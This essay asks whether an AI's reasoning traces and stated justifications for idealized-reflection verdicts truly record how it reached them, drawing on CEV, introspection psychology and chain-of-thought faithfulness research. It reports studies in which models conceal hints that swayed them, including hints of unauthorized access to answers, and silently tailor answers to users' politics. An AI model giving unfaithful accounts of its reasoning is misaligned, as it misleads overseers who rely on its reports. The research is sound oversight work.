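# Justification and record: can an AI's account of an idealized-reflection verdict show how the verdict was reached?

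## Idealized reflection and how a language model answers a question

Idealized reflection is the thinking people would do if they were better informed, clearer-headed and in no hurry. Philosophers have long used the idea to explain what is good for a person. Some AI researchers have also proposed that very capable machines work out what people would conclude after such reflection, and act on that. The machine's answer is a verdict, and anyone who receives one will probably want to know how the machine reached it. The machine could reply with an argument that makes the verdict look right, or with a true report of what produced it. Whether these are the same depends partly on what the question demands, and partly on what a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) does between receiving a question and answering it.

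### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known proposal for machines is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004). It starts with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was.

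Most questions worth putting to such a machine are much further from people's present opinions, so the full definition covers more than missing facts. It covers what people would want if they "knew more" (as in the diamond example) and "thought faster", which includes thinking better. Someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would find a simpler one if given another week. The definition also covers what people would want if they were more the people they wish they were. In another example, Fred plans to kill a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but an inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if he had less hatred in him, so the killing is not part of his volition. Finally,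 the definition has people "grow up farther together", because a person who reasoned alone in a padded cell would turn into somebody else.

The word "coherent" limits the result to what these improved people would agree on. The strength and clarity of preferences matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one in 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example: after reflection, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should not interfere with people's choice of toppings, so "people would not agree" has to be a possible verdict.

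Yudkowsky imagined calculating this with a model of each person's mind, detailed enough to estimate what would happen if the person were given new knowledge or made to think for a year, or how their opinions would change over fifty more years of growing up. He expected the results to be approximate, such as 99% confidence that a perfect calculation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. If the results varied too widely, a young system was supposed to leave the question pending or shut down safely.

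Philosophers had reached similar ideas earlier and for another purpose. A 2012 LessWrong post, which crazy88 co-wrote, traces the idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 to the "ideal-advisor" theories of the late twentieth century. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) defends a view of the type on which a thing is good for you if your fully informed self would want it for your uninformed self. A simpler test, whether you would want the thing if you were fully informed, gives the wrong answer in small cases. Looking up the session times is good for someone who wants to see a film, but the fully informed version of that person already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. Metapsychology's review of Railton's collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, quotes his central thought experiment, in which a person A gains full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and we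 ask the resulting A+ what A+ would want the ordinary A to want.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, from 1952, resembles these views and is easy to confuse with them. Firth explains moral words through the reactions of an imagined onlooker who knows all the non-moral facts and takes no side, rather than through an improved version of a particular person. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), argues that what you have reason to do depends on what you would want yourself to do if you were fully informed and fully rational. He also expects that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replied that Smith hadn't given adequate grounds for this expectation. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, still thinks there is a good answer to the question of what opens our deepest desires to reasoned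 criticism, but now thinks his 1994 answer is wrong.

This dispute matters a good deal for a machine that has to report what "people" would conclude. If reflection doesn't lead people to agree, someone has to choose whose reflection counts and how to combine the results, and settle much else that the phrase "fully informed" leaves open.

As crazy88's post explains, ideal-advisor theories try to define what is good for someone, so they need a plausible answer in every case, whereas coherent extrapolated volition is a method for finding out what is good and can be useful even if it is somewhat inaccurate. A machine's verdict is likewise an estimate, so it can be wrong. Even a correct estimate could be bad advice. The post recounts David Sobel's 1994 worry that an advisor who had experienced far better lives might see the ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and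 judge that self better off dead.

### A discussion that nobody holds

Suppose a council has to advise on whether humanity should begin settling other star systems. It asks an AI whether people today, fully informed and after long discussion, would choose to settle now or wait.

The council could instead bring a few hundred people together, brief them and let them argue for a year. They would still be far from "fully informed", but they would have done the thinking themselves. Some would have changed their minds over a specific point at a specific meeting, and anyone could ask them about it afterwards. A minority could publish a dissent. An AI that answers directly gives only a conclusion, and attributes it to people who never had the discussion or reached that conclusion.

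Nobody can check an idealized-reflection verdict just by looking at it, whereas a weather forecast can be compared with the next day's weather. Kazeev and Phan (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Position*, a paper on what values AI systems should have. Factual accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against outcomes, but views on a matter such as gender roles have no outside benchmark. In their view, coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem, because its test of correctness is still what humanity would want.

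Someone could object that there is still a fact about what people would conclude. Yudkowsky wanted to frame the question so that its answer would be a matter of simple fact, and Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* describes Railton's account as basing non-moral value on natural facts, independent of anyone's opinion. Even if there is such a fact, the council can't observe it, because it concerns what people would say under conditions that never arise. The closest available test would be to have the AI predict the outcomes of real deliberations and then hold them. Accurate predictions would be some evidence, though a year of deliberation in a meeting hall is very different from the reflection the council asked about.

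The council also can't judge the verdict by whether it seems right. It asked because present opinion might be mistaken, so a verdict that merely matched present opinion would deserve some suspicion, and one that shocked everybody might be correct. Yudkowsky imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. In Arbital's version, ancient Greeks build the machine, look at its output and are horrified that the future contains no glorious deaths in battle.

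The extent of this difficulty depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance, which is roughly how hard it would be to explain the verdict to the people it is meant to represent. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him where the diamond was, and reading the explanation is a decent check on a short-distance verdict like that. At medium distance, people would need long education and argument before the verdict looked obvious, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible. The star question is probably at medium distance, where a reader can follow an argument for waiting and still have no idea whether a better-informed humanity would accept it.

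Yudkowsky considers adding a "Last Judge", a single broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and says yes or no, though he isn't sure this safeguard is necessary. It could stop a catastrophe, but it's a poor test of accuracy, since a Greek judge would presumably have vetoed the peaceful future.

If the verdict alone can't show that it is right, it is natural to ask how the machine reached it. Yudkowsky was against this, at least for the finished system. He guessed that a machine which argued with humanity, "or even display[ed] its internal reasoning process", would hurt us, because people would start consulting it instead of working out their own philosophies. The worry is reasonable, and a council that stopped thinking once it had an AI's reasons would confirm it. But the same essay contains a safety rule against trusting any part of such a system until you have seen that it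 works better than you do, and it is hard to see how anyone could follow that rule without examining how the system reaches its answers. The council needs to examine the machine before relying on it, which doesn't require letting it lecture the public.

### From the question to the word "wait"

Yudkowsky's machine would build models of people's minds and run them forward. A language model answers the council's question by the same procedure it uses for any other question, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the model simulates a discussion or anything like one.

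Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, from a fixed vocabulary typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. For each token, the model looks up a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then computes a new list for each token from the current lists for that token and the ones before it. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. Its weights are separate numbers, fixed beforehand by training, that determine how each layer revises the lists. A model with 100 layers and lists of 10,000 numbers would compute at least a million unlabeled activations for every token.

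After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, *z*, for how well it would fit as the next piece of text. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is the "temperature". A high temperature spreads the probabilities out, and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token. The software draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

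Suppose the next token will be either "wait" or "settle", with made-up scores of 2 and 1, ignoring all other tokens. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives "wait" a probability of about 73% and "settle" about 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. So at a temperature of 1, more than a quarter of councils asking the identical question would be told "settle", very likely with a page of good reasons.

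Current models usually write a good deal before giving a final answer. They restate the problem, try out considerations, and sometimes reverse course. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and many products hide it or show users only a summary. The model samples the trace token by token, as it does all its text, but the trace can strongly affect the answer because every later token depends on the text so far. A trace that ends with the conclusion that people would hold off will normally raise the score for "wait" far above the score for "settle".

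But calculations at later tokens also draw directly on activations at earlier ones, including those in the question. Something the model computed while processing the council's wording can therefore affect the verdict without appearing in the written trace.

An account of the verdict can arise at several points in this process. The trace comes before the verdict, so its contents could have helped produce it. Reasons printed below the word "wait" are weaker evidence of how the verdict was reached than they look, because the model wrote them to fit a verdict already in the text, though they may repeat reasons from the trace. If the council returns the next day and asks why, the model runs afresh on the conversation so far, sometimes without the original trace, which some products discard, and writes a new explanation. Researchers with access to the model can also save the activations while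 the answer forms and try to work out from them how the model produced it, but that account is the researchers' interpretation of the activations.

In the invented example, the council's AI writes a trace, answers "wait", and then gives a page of reasons. A colony several light-years away could not be called back, so no later decision on Earth could undo its founders' mistakes. Stars burn for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries would give up very little. People who had talked it through for long enough would want to agree on rules before the first ship left, because afterwards every message would take years to arrive.

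The council members find nothing wrong with the page. But they know the AI might instead have answered "wait" because its training rewarded cautious-sounding answers, because the question happened to mention waiting last, or because of a chance draw at one token early in the trace. The page would read equally well in any of those cases, so they can't tell from reading it whether the reasons it gives are why the AI said "wait".

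## Giving reasons for a verdict and recording how it was reached

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favor an act, from motivating reasons, for which somebody did it. Smith relies on this distinction in *The Moral Problem*. If a bridge is unsafe, that is a normative reason to take another road, whether or not the driver knows about it. If the driver takes the other road to pass a bakery, the bakery is the motivating reason. Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) points out that someone can have a good reason for an act, know about it, do the act, and still do it for a different reason. The driver may know the bridge is unsafe and still have taken the other road because of the bakery. Knowing which road the driver takes when the bakery is closed would help show which reason moved them, whereas inspecting the bridge wouldn't settle it.

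Yudkowsky's Fred is in a similar position, since Steve may really be hurting people even though hatred is what drives the plan.

The same distinction applies to machines. An account is anything that someone offers to explain a verdict, whether or not it is true. A justification is an account that gives reasons for accepting the verdict. A record is an account, made while the process was running, that reports what actually produced the verdict. We can use these terms without deciding whether a language model has motives. A record of the council's verdict would report what led the model to write "wait" rather than "settle", which might be an argument in the trace, a habit from training, or the order of the options in the question.

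In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach made a related distinction between the context of discovery, which is how a scientist came to an idea, and the context of justification, which is how the scientist defends it to others. The standard illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him when he dozed off and dreamed of a snake biting its own tail. He told this story 25 years after publishing the structure, and some historians don't believe it. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments with benzene, whether or not the story is true. Reichenbach wanted philosophers of science to study justification and leave discovery to psychologists. A council that followed his advice would judge the AI's page of reasons on its merits and not ask where it came from. But the council has nothing comparable to the experiments chemists can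 do on benzene.

### Four combinations

An argument can be good or bad, and it can be a true or false report of what produced the verdict. The table shows the four combinations for the star question, using only two arguments.

| | Good argument: "People would wait, because nobody could undo the founders' mistakes." | Bad argument: "People would wait, because most people today say so." |
|---|---|---|
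| True report | The model weighed this point in its trace, and would have answered "settle" without it. | The model took its answer from present-day opinion. |
| False report | The model answered "wait" because the question mentioned waiting last. | The model answered "wait" because the question mentioned waiting last. |

The second argument is bad because the council asked its question in case present opinion was mistaken. But if the argument truly reported how the verdict was reached, it would be very useful, because the council would know what was wrong with the verdict and could set it aside.

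A model's stated reasoning can be both a bad argument and a false report of how it reached its answer, even though a model that invents a reason could just as well invent a good one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, while working out the perimeter of a triangle, miscalculates the longest side as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct length of 13 without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

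A careful reader can tell which column an account belongs in, but needs another kind of evidence to identify the row, because each argument has the same wording in both rows.

### How well people report their own reasons

People often give good arguments for a judgment that are false reports of how they reached it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

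In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. These pairs doubled how often students gave target words such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Asked why they had thought of Tide, students said it was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. About half of the students who gave a target word would have given it without any cue, so some of these explanations were probably right, but they sounded the same as the wrong ones.

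Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked about their own thinking answer from general ideas about what usually causes what, rather than from memory. The best evidence for this comes from a study in which 152 students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, with a description of a messy crib removed for some of them. Removing it made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. But 86% of those who had read the description said that it had added to the effect, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same. If this explanation is right, people's reports will be accurate when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. An argument about irreversible mistakes sounds like a plausible cause of the verdict "wait", unlike the order of the options.

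Nisbett and Wilson listed several weaknesses in these studies. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. The stockings' position may have been only one of several causes, and some shoppers may have denied it to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves making it. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help the council, which wants to know the causes.

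People can also report their reasons much more accurately than this. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between movies, that differed in nine respects. Participants then said how much weight they had given each one, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies, where 1 is perfect agreement. Participants also did better than observers who had seen all their choices, so they probably weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behavior. They were less accurate about which mental shortcuts they had used. I take this as strong evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the stocking study. But the researchers could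 establish that the reports were accurate only by checking them against 100 choices per person.

Moral opinions are closer to the council's question than stockings or movies. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once, as judged from transcripts by raters who didn't know the original answers.

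Participants may have noticed more swaps than they reported. In the first experiment of this type, people chose the more attractive of two faces and reported only 13% of the times the experimenter handed them the other one. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured the pupils of 64 participants in a computer version. Pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not the participant reported a swap, and participants often didn't report swaps they had noticed. If the same is true of moral opinions, people know their own minds better than the earlier experiments suggested. But their accounts look worse, because someone who notices the swap and explains the choice anyway is defending a choice they know they didn't make.

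Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) argues that a quick intuition normally produces a moral judgment and the reasoning comes afterwards, mostly to persuade other people. Haidt's opening example is a story about incest between adult siblings, written so that the usual objections don't apply. Many people condemn it, bring up dangers the story has ruled out, and end by saying that they can't explain why it's wrong but know that it is. Hall and colleagues thought their results partly supported this view and partly counted against it. Someone with a strong gut feeling about government surveillance should have felt that something was off when defending the opposite position, so argument may shape moral opinions more than Haidt's theory allows.

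*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman 2020) defends giving reasons after the fact as a way of learning from one's own behavior. Instincts, habits and social norms can contain useful information that a person has never put into words. Someone who avoids an alley out of habit, and then decides that it must be dangerous, has made up a reason, but the reason may be true and may help them judge other alleys. Other psychologists disagreed. Thomas and Sarnecka replied that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate, and Altay and Mercier (2020) argued that its purpose is to protect a person's reputation.

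Even if Cushman is right, the benefit depends on where the behavior came from. If a model answered "wait" because it had absorbed many human arguments about irreversible choices, it might produce something worth knowing by explaining itself. But if the order of the options decided the answer, the explanation has nothing to recover. The council can't tell which happened without a record.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

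In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical problem.

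Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, because people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Similarly, a council might find over the years that the AI's better-argued verdicts were more reliable without knowing how the AI reached them.

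Tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions, and some are doubtful. A model that samples its trace one token at a time could reach "wait" on the council's question through different reasoning in two runs, and each trace could be correct about its own run. It therefore seems too strong to assume, as is common, that a model which gives similar answers to similar questions must have reasoned similarly, so that two very different explanations can't both be faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still defines faithfulness much as Jacovi and Goldberg do, and calls measuring it an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

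Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simplified explanations of AI systems to Newton's physics, which is good enough for most engineering but not for GPS satellites. An engineer who knows where the simplification stops being accurate can use it safely, but a layperson who doesn't may be misled. A record for the council could therefore leave out nearly all of the model's activations and still be good enough, as long as it included whatever would have changed "wait" to "settle".

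### Four conditions for a reasoning trace

Barez and colleagues apply the idea to reasoning traces. They consider an account faithful if it identifies the factors that mattered in producing the answer and correctly describes how those factors fit together. They break faithfulness down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

Causal relevance means that the steps in the trace affect the answer. If someone can replace a statement with its opposite and still get the same answer, that statement had no effect. For example, the council's AI might write that nobody could call a colony back. If an experimenter changes this to say that calling one back would be easy, and the AI still answers "wait", the point was irrelevant to the verdict.

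Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues use the example of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, which has a perimeter of 30 cm. Suppose the prompt also falsely states that the perimeter is 32 cm. A model might work through the geometry correctly, then copy 32 from the prompt without mentioning it. Every step before the last would be correct, but the answer would have come from the false statement.

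Completeness requires the trace to disclose every critical factor, though not every internal calculation. A trace could be incomplete even if everything in it were true. For example, it might correctly report that the argument about irreversible mistakes moved the model towards "wait", but omit that this argument would not have been enough if the question hadn't also mentioned waiting last.

Soundness, which requires the steps to meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or the law, fits awkwardly with the other conditions. Barez and colleagues say that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly, but shortly afterwards they describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. Taken strictly, the condition would rule out the account in the table that correctly reports a bad argument, even though that account would show the council exactly why to distrust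 the verdict. A developer could also pass the test by tidying up the wording of the trace without changing the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg don't use correct answers to test faithfulness, for a similar reason. An explanation of a wrong answer should be as easy to test as an explanation of a right one, and comparing the model's reasoning with what it should have been brings plausibility back into the test.

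It seems better to treat soundness as a separate question about the argument, though unsound steps are still a warning sign. When the model miscalculated a side of the triangle as 16 and got the right total anyway, the error showed that something outside the written steps had produced the answer.

Researchers often treat traces as records of how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought in their abstracts, and had the language model GPT-4o sort them by how much they relied on traces to explain a model. GPT-4o classified 21.7% as having a method or a safety argument that would fail if the traces were unfaithful, for example because the researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading them. This group included 14 of the 35 papers in medicine and 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems. Such reliance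 is risky because, in experiments with planted hints, traces often left out the hint that had swayed the answer.

The 21.7% figure may be too high. A person who classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels disagreed about ten that GPT-4o had counted as relying on traces. If GPT-4o counted about 22 of those 100, in line with its overall rate, the person disputed nearly half of them. Most of the disputed papers used traces in their method without explicitly claiming that the traces explained the model, so the figure depends partly on what counts as relying on traces.

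Barez and colleagues think it is fair to expect more of a machine than of the shoppers with their stockings. In important matters, other people can check a person's story against documents and other evidence. Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning, and researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's brain.

### Whether a good argument is enough

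The strongest objection is that only the argument matters. If the council has a good argument for waiting, it can act on that argument, and rejecting the argument because of its origin would be a logical mistake.

The objection is correct for a mathematical proof. Andreas Maier's "The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims..." (December 2026) reports that on November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved how many operations it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. In the standard linear-circuit model, where every step adds or rescales numbers, the minimum for *n* numbers is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. A computer has checked the proof, which is written in Lean, a language for verifying every step against fixed rules. Mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. But they don't need to know whether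 the AI reached the proof by deep insight or by trying a million things at random, because a false proof would have failed the check either way.

Only some of the claims on the council's page of reasons are easy to check, such as how long stars burn or how long a message takes to cross several light-years. The page also includes a prediction that people who had talked it through for long enough would want to agree on rules before the first ship left. Astronomy can't confirm that prediction, which is more like the result of an opinion poll. A pollster who announces that 62% of voters support a new bridge can add excellent reasons for wanting one, but readers believe the figure because the pollster asked a proper sample of voters. They would stop believing it if they learned that the pollster had asked nobody.

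A little probability makes the point more exact. Let W stand for the claim that people would choose to wait, and E for the council receiving the answer "wait" with a persuasive page attached. By Bayes' rule,

odds of W after E = odds of W before E × P(E given W) / P(E given not-W)

Suppose the council starts with even odds that people would wait. If the AI produces E 90% of the time when people would wait and 30% of the time when they wouldn't, the fraction is 3, and the council should now be 75% confident. If the order of the options decides the answer, E is equally likely whether or not people would wait, so the fraction is 1 and the council has learned nothing about what people would conclude. The page could be identical in both cases even though the process differs, and a record is evidence about the process.

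This calculation treats the page only as a sign that the AI has found something out. Council members can also assess the argument themselves, and it may contain a point they had missed. They can use that point, just as a doctor can use a model's textbook explanation to check its diagnosis, even if the model actually copied the diagnosis from similar patients. Barez and colleagues, who discuss this example, grant that the explanation has some value but worry that it can hide errors the model will repeat. The doctor can also order another test, and for a short-distance verdict like the one about Fred's box, the council could likewise open the box. The further a verdict is from what people can check for themselves, the more of its credibility has to come from the procedure.

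Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, care about whether humanity ought to wait, and they treat people's conclusions after long reflection as at best evidence about that. On their view, if the page contains a good argument that waiting is right, the council has what it needs, and the AI's route to the argument is as irrelevant as Kekulé's snake. This position is reasonable, but it answers a different question from the council's. The council would also have to judge the moral argument without an equivalent of Lean to check it, and competent philosophers often disagree about such arguments. Where the premises rest on someone's judgment, it matters whether that judgment came from a process likely to find the truth. Realists have particular reason to care about this, because a bad process can entirely miss a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's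 opinion.

On some other views the procedure matters even more. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes cases in which no independent standard exists and an outcome is fair only because a fair procedure led to it, as with a series of fair bets. He points out that people must actually carry out the procedure in such cases, because a distribution of winnings isn't fair just because fair bets could have produced it. If a verdict gets its authority in this way, a good argument for "wait" can't substitute for carrying out the process.

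### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For the star verdict, the forum could be the council, a court or the public. Since nobody can fine or dismiss a language model, the actor would presumably be the company or agency that ran the AI.

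Bovens's definition requires explanation as well as justification. The council needs to know what the operator's system did, which good arguments for the verdict don't show. It also needs a reason to accept the result, which even a perfect record may not provide, because the system may have done something foolish.

The forum also needs to ask questions whose answers could turn out to be wrong. A capable model can keep producing arguments in response to "Why would people wait?", but "Would the answer have been 'settle' if the question had listed the options the other way round?" has a definite answer that someone other than the operator could check. Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations of AI decisions to make it easier for people to contest them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) adds that people also need, among other things, a way to lodge a challenge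 and a process for reviewing it.

A false account does the most damage when the forum passes judgment. If the operator gives the council the argument about irreversible mistakes, but the order of the options determined the verdict, the council will be judging reasoning that didn't produce the verdict. It may well approve, and the operator will then have no reason to fix the fault before the next question.

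## Testing whether the reasoning written before an answer produces it

A reasoning trace comes before the verdict, so it could have helped produce the verdict, but coming first doesn't prove that it did. Researchers mostly test this by changing something in the question and checking whether the trace mentions it, or by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

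A hint test adds a hint to a question and checks whether a model swayed by the hint mentions it in its reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hint counts as having swayed the model only if the answer changes to the hinted option. For those cases only, a judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

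Nisbett and Wilson's detergent study had much the same design. The experimenter knows one cause of the answers and can compare the explanations with it. But some of their students would have named Tide without any cue, and sampling creates the same problem with models. With the made-up odds used earlier, 73% for "wait" and 27% for "settle", two runs of the council's question would disagree about 39% of the time without any hint. If the answer changed by chance, a trace that doesn't mention the hint hasn't omitted a cause of the change.

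A tester can correct for this by counting the chance switches. Suppose there are 1,000 questions like the council's, each with two possible answers. The tester asks each one plainly, then asks it again with a hint that names whichever answer the AI didn't give. 300 answers switch, and 60 of those 300 traces mention the hint, which looks like an acknowledgment rate of 20%. The tester then asks all 1,000 questions once more without a hint, and 100 answers switch anyway. The hint was therefore responsible for only about 200 of the 300 switches:

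corrected rate = mentions / (switches with the hint − switches without it) = 60 / (300 − 100) = 30%

This assumes that all 60 mentions came from answers the hint really changed. If some came from chance switches, the true rate is lower.

Researchers can also make chance switches rarer. *CRoS* (2026) used hints toward wrong answers, kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint, and made the questions open-ended so that the model was unlikely to guess the hinted answer. The star question has two possible answers and no answer key, so a tester would have to count chance switches instead.

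Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. According to Young, they biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and the models changed their answers without ever mentioning the cue in their traces. Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long traces before they answer, and these traces might disclose such influences more often.

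The best-known results for such models come from a study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, summarized in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, on average across the types of hint. For a more worrying class of hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In Anthropic's example, a model gets a medical question about what increases cancer risk, with a hint that the answer is fish. It writes a long explanation of why fish is correct and never mentions the hint. That explanation is a justification in the sense used here, even though it comes before the answer.

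Both models are now several generations old, and the rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 exam questions, using six types of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which the hint had changed the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure in Chen's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the developer may have updated the model, and that the judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment.

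The measured rate depends heavily on the judge. When Young had two systems judge the same traces, the overall rates were 69.7% and 82.6%, and the rates for hints from a professor were 53.9% and 97.3%. The system with the higher rates began with a keyword search and passed any trace containing a phrase like "the professor believes", whereas the other assessed whether the model's answer depended on the hint. A model could write that the professor is probably wrong, find other grounds for the professor's answer, and still pass the keyword search.

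The type of hint closest to the council's worry adds no words. Young reordered the options so that the target answer always came first. This changed only 186 answers in nearly 6,000 attempts, too few for a useful comparison with the other hints. That is mildly reassuring about the order of the options, but these were exam questions with right answers, which most of the models usually knew. The order could affect the answer more when a question has no known answer.

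A rougher count, based only on keywords, found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers that users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A council that receives only the page of reasons may therefore miss a cause that is visible in the trace.

### Hints that arrive through tools

Besides reading the question, an AI advising a real council would probably look through minutes, emails and earlier reports, and any of these might reveal which answer the council wanted.

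Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this on 15 open-weight models with a set of prompts called FACE-Eval. Each of 5,000 prompts contained a clue to the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clue showed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call (a request from the model to another program, such as one that fetches emails). Some clues summarized the preference, and others were raw messages or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. The researchers counted an answer only if the same model had not taken a firm position when given the scenario without a clue. This check serves the same purpose as the second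 plain run in the worked count.

The trace also had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user. A trace that mentions the user's politics once and then supports the matching side throughout would pass an ordinary hint test, which requires only a mention, but fail this one.

Between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the clue arrived. Among those answers, all 15 models stated the intention less often when the clue came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo seldom followed clues from tools, so Gema and colleagues also measured how often each model followed the clue without saying so, as a share of all counted prompts. That share was between 3 and 21 points higher with tools. Every model also stated the intention less often with raw material than with summaries.

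Telling models to attribute everything they use to its source narrowed the gap in openness between clues from tools and clues in user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message. In a separate test, another language model tried to pick out the tailored answers. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and letting it read the traces improved its score by less than 0.02.

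Gema and colleagues wrote the tool calls themselves, so the models hadn't chosen to look anything up. Matching someone's politics also takes little reasoning, so a model may not need to write that reasoning down. Even so, the results give the council reason to doubt that the AI's trace includes everything that influenced its answer. If the AI had found minutes in which the chair favored waiting, it could discuss colonies at length in its trace without mentioning that it had taken the chair's view into account.

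### Changing the trace

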